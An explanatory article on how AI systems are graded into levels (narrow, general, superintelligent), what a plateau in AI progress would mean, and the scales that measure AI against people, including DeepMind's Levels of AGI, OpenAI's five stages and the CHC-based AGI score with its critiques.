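# Levels of artificial intelligence and what a plateau would mean for society

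## What is meant by a level of AI and by a plateau

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that ordinarily takes human intelligence, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray, writing a program or proving a theorem. People in the field sort AI systems into levels by how many kinds of work each can do and how well. Narrow AI performs well in one domain or a small set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches a human across most cognitive tasks, although definitions differ on which human, which tasks and what counts as proof. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds humans across virtually all domains.

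AI may not pass through all of these levels, though discussion of them often assumes it will. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress will soon level off near human intelligence or continue to systems that outdo large organizations of people, and they leave the question open. A society that lived with AI at an intermediate level for decades would differ from one that passed through the same level in a year. Describing that difference requires knowing what stopped advancing and at what level, but people use both "level" and "plateau" loosely.

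### Narrow and general AI

How well a system performs is separate from how many kinds of task it can perform. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to continue a text and so can answer questions in words) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser quotes, holds that AGI arrived with those models because there was no limit to what one could ask of them. Most people who use the term today mean something much stronger.

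The line between narrow and general AI is hard to draw. *Levels of AGI*, the Google DeepMind scale that most later work starts from, has only these two categories. In the examples given in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, generating images and predicting protein shapes count as narrow, while general systems also handle tasks such as learning a new skill. The survey also reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who regard generality as a matter of degree and propose five grades.

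Protein prediction models are hard to classify as either narrow or general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts them as "general-purpose AI" because researchers can adapt them to related problems, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that calling one narrow because it "only does language" stretches the idea of a single domain until it means nothing. The paper proposes judging breadth by how much human adjustment a system needs before it works in a new setting, so a system needing a hundred interventions per deployment is narrower than one needing ten. By that test, most of today's large models are still mostly narrow. Whatever the test, breadth is a matter of degree, and progress could stop at any degree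 without crossing a line that everyone recognizes.

### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. A system qualified if it could replace a person at tasks such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle, whether or not it was conscious. The paper predicts that such systems will develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence" rather than settling at the human level.

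Gubrud's phrase did not catch on until others coined it again. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls as too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. The editors saw two problems with the obvious alternative, "strong AI". It implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed unfair to a chess computer like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also had doubts about the new name, since no real intelligence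 is totally general.

The book's own definition differs from Gubrud's in a way that still matters. It asks for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, for the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and for the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers built it. Gubrud's test is whether the machine can take over the work, and the book's test leans on whether it can learn. A system trained in advance on nearly every existing job, but unable to pick up a new one, would go a long way toward passing the first and would fail the second. (Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes the two look closer than they were.)

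### How present systems are made and improved

The leading systems are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Engineers call the strengths of these connections weights, and they use an algorithm to set them rather than choosing them by hand. In *pre-training*, developers run an immense collection of text, images and other material through the network. A language model learns to predict the next word, and whenever it predicts wrongly, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has broad information but whose output is unpolished.

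*Post-training* refines the base model. Developers may continue training on examples from one field, such as radiology. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of output become more common. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Much of the recent progress has come in fields that allow automatic checks.

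A trained model can also do better if it uses more computing to answer each question, which engineers call *test-time compute*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately answered "sugar cube". A "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and gave the better answer, "coffee bean". Reasoning this way takes extra computing every time someone asks a question.

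Developers then add *tools*, software that lets the model search the web, run code, keep notes and operate a computer. A model with tools becomes an *agent* when it has a goal and some freedom to plan its own steps. One person can run several agents. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had at least four running at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In more elaborate setups, the agents respond to one another. Genewein and colleagues mention tournaments in which agents pit hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs against each other.

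It is hard to say what a level measures, because the same model can pass or fail a task depending on its tools and on how long it may run. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, and concede the awkward result that a system can count as more intelligent because it was given a tool. Developers therefore have several ways to improve a system. Until about the end of 2024, most gains came from larger models and more pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains since then have come increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use. Disappointing returns from one method are therefore weak evidence that AI progress as a whole has stalled.

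As of December 2026, the best AI systems do a wide range of computer work with little supervision. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model fills in forms, updates customer records, does online research, analyzes scientific data, and builds and tests websites. AI given large budgets has gone well beyond office work. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics and can steer robots through jobs such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Yet systems of the same generation fail at much of what a competent employee does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)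 estimates that agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varies by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six leading models on the real work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Researchers call this uneven profile *jagged*.

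### Why people want levels

Several groups of people need more than a list of what each system can do, so levels are still useful even when abilities are this uneven.

Researchers and the public want to compare AI systems and to know how far along the field is. Burnell and colleagues complain that, without an agreed measure, people often underestimate or overhype the tools they already have. Forecasters also need a defined event to predict. At present they use different ones, so two forecasters who agree on every technical question can still name different years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews these events. One is the arrival of a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another is a score across ten mental abilities, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27 percent and GPT-5 reached 57 percent. Other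 forecasters prefer "transformative AI", which they define by its effect, usually a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

The definition of AGI matters more when a contract depends on it. OpenAI and Microsoft once made part of their partnership depend on the arrival of AGI. Both sides need to agree on a test for such a clause beforehand, since afterwards one of them will gain from saying that AGI has arrived.

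Safety rules also need levels, but mostly for particular abilities rather than for intelligence as a whole. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because, after testing, they could not rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A system could pass a threshold for a single dangerous skill like this one while remaining far from AGI on any definition.

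### Three things that people call a plateau

*Frontier capability* is the hardest work that the best existing systems can do, regardless of cost. Strictly, a *plateau* is a period of years in which frontier capability barely rises. But people also say that AI has plateaued when a given capability stops getting cheaper, or when the technology stops spreading to new users. These events have different causes, and any of them can happen without the others.

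The pocket calculator stopped getting better at everyday arithmetic almost as soon as it was invented, and most of its effect on daily life came after that. A machine from the early 1970s multiplied two numbers correctly, and a new one can do no better. But early calculators were expensive instruments for engineers and accountants. Over the following decades the price fell until companies gave calculators away as advertising, and use spread to schoolchildren and shopkeepers and eventually to everyone with a phone.

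Something similar could happen with AI, because some methods lower cost without advancing the frontier. In *distillation*, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". This produces a capable student cheaply, but it requires a better model to copy, so it cannot by itself improve the best systems. Hardware and algorithms matter more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together these lower the cost of running a fixed workload at least fourfold a year. Both estimates come from a period when the frontier was also advancing, and some of the savings probably came from the research that advanced it, so the estimates may not hold if the frontier stops.

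AI adoption and AI capability can advance at different rates. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, February 2026) put AI use at over half the population in some countries and below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. With a gap that large, use could keep spreading for years even if models stopped improving. The gap could also persist while models improve quickly, if people lack internet connections, money or a reason to use AI.

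People also see plateaus when the most capable models are still improving. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for a thousand household uses. Someone who uses AI only for recipes and polite emails could truthfully say they see no improvement. Tests can also hide progress when systems approach the top score. METR, a research group in California, rates models by how long their hardest software tasks would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR could only place one model from February 2026 between 5 and 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities were growing fast and getting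 harder to measure.

Cost and capability are also more closely linked for AI than for calculators. A model can do better by computing for longer, so cheaper computing lets people attempt problems that nobody could afford to before. Defining the frontier as what AI can do "at whatever cost" separates the two in principle. In practice every budget has a limit, and a few years of falling prices might look like progress even without new ideas.

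The comparison with a calculator makes AI look more reliable than it is. A calculator's arithmetic stopped improving because it was already correct, so an accountant could rely on it without redoing the sum. AI that stalled at its present level would keep the faults that Hong found at Epoch AI, and people would have to go on checking the results for much of their work, however little those results cost to produce.

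## Scales that grade performance, generality and autonomy

Because the abilities of AI systems are so uneven, the single label "AGI" leaves out much of what an employer or a regulator needs to know. *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the Levels of AGI (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), proposes a grid instead. Its rows grade how well a system performs, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. A separate scale grades how much people let a system do by itself.

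### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. They would judge a system by its capabilities rather than the process behind them, so a machine need not be conscious or think as people do. They also require both generality and performance, so they reject Agüera y Arcas's view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. A model that writes code but often gets it wrong has breadth but does not perform well enough.

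A system must perform cognitive tasks to qualify. Physical skills add to its generality but are not required. Morris and colleagues also require *metacognitive* tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use. They want testers to choose tasks that people value in real life, even when other tasks would be easier to score, and they call this ecological validity. They also prefer a series of levels to a single threshold.

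The remaining principle is to measure potential rather than deployment. A system's ability to do a job counts even if laws or ethical objections keep the system out of the workplace. Under this definition, a country could have AGI for years while most of its jobs stayed the same.

### The grid and the ratings of 2023

The table gives the levels, with some of the systems that Morris and colleagues placed at each in September 2023.

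| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
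| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

Morris and colleagues later renamed Level 4 "Exceptional". They think Competent AGI most closely matches most older ideas of AGI, and place OpenAI's economic definition higher, at Level 4.

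The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. This choice makes a large difference for rarer skills. If one adult in a hundred can do a job, the median person in that group is at about the 99.5th percentile of all adults, so a machine rated Competent at that job would outperform nearly everyone.

A system must reach a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to earn that level as its general rating, and it may do much better on some. The language models of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level. Morris and colleagues judged them only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall. Those ratings are now out of date, as models have since proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed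 to prove for years.

The 2023 rating of DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, shows how hard it is to measure a system's potential. DALL-E 2 drew better than most people can, and Morris and colleagues rated it Expert. But many users could not write the descriptions needed to get its best work, and some bought them from specialists in online markets. Morris and colleagues suggest that the system may have been only Competent for ordinary users. They conclude that tests should approximate performance in actual use, which is hard to reconcile with their principle of ignoring deployment.

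### Why autonomy has its own scale

The autonomy scale also runs from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a person does everything. At Level 1, AI is a tool for minor steps, such as checking grammar. At Level 2, AI is a consultant that does substantial work, such as summarizing a set of documents, but only when asked. At Level 3, the person and the AI collaborate as equals. At Level 4, the AI takes the lead while a person guides it or does some subtasks. At Level 5, the AI works alone.

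Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance because better performance allows new ways of working but doesn't require anyone to adopt them. Even with perfect self-driving cars, a learner would need to drive unaided during lessons and the licensing exam, and some people would drive for pleasure. An employer may likewise use a very capable system only as a consultant because its rare mistakes are too damaging. Autonomy could therefore plateau while performance was still rising.

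"Levels of AGI" (2023) predicted that autonomy would rise with performance, and that full autonomy (Autonomy Level 5) would probably require a general system at performance Level 4 or above. Developers have since given considerable autonomy to systems that many people would rate lower. OpenAI reports that its researchers delegate work to agents all day, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Among successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. This way of working is close to Autonomy Level 4 and well short of Level 5.

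### Placing two current systems

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Anyone placing Astra in the grid has to settle several questions that Morris and colleagues left open.

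The tester must first choose the tasks. The Next Web (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra can do financial modelling, prepare taxes and develop video games with little supervision. If all the tasks are of this kind, Competent AGI seems a reasonable rating for Astra, and perhaps a cautious one. Learning a new skill is harder to score, because a model can follow a manual it is given without any change to its weights, and a tester may or may not count that as learning.

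The tester must also decide what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a model performs at the Expert level on 60 of 100 tasks, at the Competent level on 25 and at the Emerging level on 15. If "most tasks" means more than half, the model is an Expert AGI. If it means 80 percent, the model is a Competent AGI, because it reaches at least that level on 85 tasks. If it means 90 percent, the model is an Emerging AGI, the rating ChatGPT had in 2023. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high but decline to name one.

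A system's rating also depends on who counts as a "skilled adult". For tax preparation, the term could mean everyone who fills in their own return or only people who do it for a living. Hong's trial at Epoch AI compared a later version of Astra with what the group expects of its staff, and Astra fell short. That standard is demanding, and a system could miss it and still beat the median skilled adult.

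Finally, testers have to say which version of Astra they are testing. According to The Next Web, the model reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Few security professionals can do that, so a Level 4 rating for this one skill seems plausible. But the released versions block the most advanced of these abilities, so a rating based on the model's potential will be higher than one based on what customers can use.

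Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Its software is a narrow system that does one clearly limited job, so it might seem easier to place on these scales. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, the cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. At intersections, they had 15 injury-causing collisions with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404.

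These figures compare Waymo with the human average, but the grid uses percentiles. At the human rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have an injury crash about once in 22 years. Most drivers have none in a given year, and a minority who drive drunk or recklessly may account for much of the total. Waymo is very probably better than the median driver. An Expert rating requires it to be better than the most careful tenth of drivers, and the average can't show whether it is, because that depends on how crashes are distributed among drivers.

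Waymo's cars have also made elementary mistakes. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, one tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing repeated incursions into zones where people were working. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. A licensed driver with a far worse crash record would usually know to stay out of a work zone. Morris and colleagues give no rule for weighing an excellent average against such mistakes.

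### The record of the driving levels

Morris and colleagues cite the levels of driving automation as the model for their own. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes them in *J3016* (2021). Level 0 has no automation. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car controls both, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

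These levels describe how the car and the driver divide the work, and a car can drive badly at any of them. So they are closer to the autonomy scale than to the grid they inspired.

Carmakers have spent years at Level 2, and their attempt to move to Level 3 went poorly. Mercedes introduced a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2021, and BMW followed two years later, but both companies have dropped Level 3 from their newest flagship cars. *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* (Jacobs) reports that in the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. Owners paid for the equipment and then $2,500 a year to use it. *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* (Interia) adds that Level 3 moves responsibility for a crash from the driver to the manufacturer, and that BMW found the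 system expensive to develop and to bring into line with regulations. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW blames weak demand for the decision and is still developing the technology.

Yet Level 2 cars kept improving. BMW's newer highway assistant drives at up to 130 kilometers per hour, changes lanes by itself and moves from one motorway to another. Mercedes classifies its replacement for Drive Pilot as "Level 2++", an informal label that is not an SAE level. Both systems remain at Level 2 because the driver must still watch the road.

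Meanwhile, companies that skipped Level 3 did well. Waymo, whose taxis operate at Level 4, grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. An intermediate level can thus be worse business than the levels on either side of it. Level 3 drivers must stay ready to take over, so they gain little free time, while the manufacturer takes on most of the risk.

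A long stay at one level of autonomy is weak evidence that AI has stalled. With cars, liability and cost kept drivers watching the road while the software improved. But offices may hand over control sooner than drivers did, because a mistake in a draft report usually cannot kill someone within seconds, as a mistake on the road can.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale with five stages. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organizations, which do the work of an entire organization. In Bloomberg's account, carried by The Edge Singapore, agents would act for a user over several days. OpenAI's executives had drawn up the stages and might change them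 after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

OpenAI's scale has no percentiles or pass marks. Its stages are different uses of AI more than degrees of one quality, and systems need not reach them in order. For example, AI has already contributed important new mathematics, which belongs to the fourth stage, while OpenAI's agents, which belong to the third, still need human help with many tasks that would take a person less than a day.

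OpenAI seems to have stopped using the levels in public. That July it called them a work in progress and promised to "share more soon", according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). Its September 2026 account of AI in its own research does not mention them. There, OpenAI measures its progress against two goals: an automated "research intern", which it says it has achieved, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

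In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p* scores −log *p* for that piece. Log-perplexity is the average score over text that the model did not see in training, and lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's results as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems.

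Perplexity avoids most of the judgments that the grid requires, since nobody has to choose a list of tasks or a group of skilled adults. But it does not show what a model can do, and Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless want AI companies to use perplexity in setting limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Someone would have to add the comparison with people, because a perplexity score does not include one.

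### An audit of the grid

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, audits several definitions of AGI to see whether independent judges could use them to decide whether a system qualifies. The paper scores each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it provides a test that others could repeat, requires breadth that a claimant cannot adjust afterwards, says whether the system must be autonomous, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time.

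The Levels of AGI score high on breadth and autonomy and partial on the other three criteria. Definitions based on human psychology and on learning new puzzles score slightly better, while OpenAI's economic definition scores partial on all five. No definition scores high on all five. Aguilera Briones also applies the definitions to a common claim from 2023 to 2025, that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks. A definition that counts only task performance could support this claim, but the Levels of AGI did not, because they placed the systems of the time at the Emerging level.

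These scores are one person's opinion. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and says that nobody has checked whether other judges would agree. The specific criticisms are more useful than the scores because readers can check them against the original paper.

One valid criticism is that the mapping from percentiles to levels remains open. Morris and colleagues state exact percentiles for performance on a task, but the rating applies to a whole system. The hypothetical model with 100 tasks therefore received three different ratings from identical scores.

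Another problem is who may revise the scale. A laboratory that builds AI wrote it, rated its competitors' systems and its own, and set no procedure for changing the scale or appealing a rating. Aguilera Briones does not take this as evidence that the ratings were self-serving. Revision can be informal. Morris and colleagues announced the change from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" in a footnote, and the audit still uses the old name. A new name does no harm, but a laboratory could move a threshold in the same way, and a contract or a law might depend on that threshold. SAE International at least issues dated versions of its driving levels, and *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) traces how they expanded over ten years to cover people's roles as well as technical terms. SAE is not wholly independent of the industry either, since it aims to keep the document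 consistent with current industry practice.

Morris and colleagues answer the complaint that no system will ever pass every test by arguing that broad but imperfect generality is enough, because individual people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. Generality is then a matter of degree, although the grid has only two columns for it. But they also write that showing a system is not an AGI at some level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The two positions are consistent only if some failures matter more than others, and Morris and colleagues do not say which. For example, a system that fails at writing poetry and one that fails to notice its own mistakes could each pass 90 tasks out of 100 and receive the same rating, even though only the second would need someone to check everything it did.

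## Measuring a system against the range of human abilities

A count of failed tasks does not show which abilities a system lacks. Psychologists faced the same problem with people, and for over a century they have sorted mental tests by the abilities each one draws on. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use that work in *A Definition of AGI* to score AI systems from 0 to 100 percent. A system that scores 100 percent is an AGI, which they define as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

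### The AGI score

The score takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through factor analysis. This statistical method finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually good at repeating lists of words, both tests probably measure short-term memory. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most of the main intelligence tests for people now follow this theory.

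One standard taxonomy lists 16 broad human abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and turned the rest into ten domains for testing machines. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points of a system's total score.

Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or whether a shopper who picks up a can of moldy potato chips is likely to know about the mold. To test memory, a tester can ask for the main conflict in a film from last weekend. To check whether a model makes things up, the tester can ask about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place.

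| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

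Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means learning from recent experience and retaining what was learned. GPT-5 could discuss the draft of a novel within one conversation but had to read it again the next day. Developers work around this by giving a model very long texts to read at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That now looks too pessimistic, since agents have completed the conversion of a large program over several days. But a system that can finish a long project by relying on its notes still may not learn a new colleague's preferences.

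These scores date from October 2025 and do not describe current systems. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model* still used the 2025 scores in November. A current model would very probably score higher, but nobody seems to have published newer scores.

The score also has a ceiling in each domain. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the theorems AI has proved since then cannot raise the total. If developers never solved long-term memory, the score would stop at 90 percent or lower, even if AI made discoveries beyond the ability of any human mathematician. The AGI score can therefore plateau while frontier capability keeps improving.

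The standard of 100 percent is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered all ten domains, not just someone with a college degree. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or musical judgment. Graders may also disagree about whether a system has solved a task, because the framework describes tasks rather than providing a fixed exam. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

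### What an average hides

A system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposes a different way to calculate the total. An ordinary average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another, and Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain.

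The proposal uses the *generalized mean*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, it is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which divides *n* by the sum of the scores' reciprocals.

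A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an arithmetic mean of (90 + 10) / 2 = 50, a geometric mean of √(90 × 10) = 30, and a harmonic mean of 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18. As the power mean's exponent *p* falls further, the mean approaches 10, the weaker score. For a system that scores 50 in both domains, all of these means equal 50.

The choice of exponent is an assumption about how far one ability can substitute for another. For a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in the other, the arithmetic mean rises from 50 to 55 when either score goes up by ten points. The geometric mean rises from 30 to about 42 if the weak score goes up by ten, but only to about 32 if the strong score does.

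The right assumption depends on the work, so no single exponent is right for every employer. Suppose the two domains are translation and bookkeeping. If an office has equal amounts of each and can assign them separately, the system can do about half of the work, and the arithmetic mean describes it well. If every job requires translating a foreign company's accounts and then checking them, the system's weak bookkeeping spoils nearly every job, and a low exponent is more realistic.

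Fourati avoids choosing a single exponent by averaging the results for all exponents from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent. (Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58 percent, one percentage point above the original figure.) Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 percent would add only 3 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, but it would raise the geometric mean from 16 percent to roughly 55 percent.

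The figure of 16 is very sensitive to how scores at or near zero are treated. One zero makes a geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on the number chosen. If a tester credited GPT-5 with 1 percent for memory storage, its geometric mean would be about 39. Few people would care about the difference between almost no memory and 1 percent of a human's, so it is a poor reason to more than double a score.

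Fourati cites other tests as support, but the comparison is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale. GPT-5's 24 percent is fairly close to the 18 percent that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. The best models have since passed 95 percent on those puzzles, though their abilities remain plainly uneven.

Averages would be less misleading if AI abilities rose and fell together, as people's abilities tend to. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does fairly well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern "general intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued over general intelligence largely without referring to this meaning.

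The pattern seems to be weakening in AI. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that one common factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent once reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are not many, but the fall fits what users of these systems see. A good result in mathematics has become weaker evidence that the same model will be good at something else.

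Human tests may also measure something different in machines. The same paper describes how researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and then by their behavior on matching tasks. The rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the tests tended to rank lower on the tasks. Sexism and racism are attitudes rather than mental abilities, so the result does not directly discredit the AGI score. But it means that a century of evidence about what a test shows in people cannot be assumed to apply to AI.

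### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues, whose 2026 framework comes from the laboratory behind the Levels of AGI, do without a total. They propose ten *faculties* and compare a system with people on each one. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
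- executive functions, such as planning, resisting an impulse and switching between ways of thinking

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed is not a category because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues would still measure it. Learning has its own category, whereas the AGI score covers it mainly under memory.

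Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks, each testing a particular ability. They keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train a model on the answers, and have an independent party check both the tasks and the results. Next, they give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each ability.

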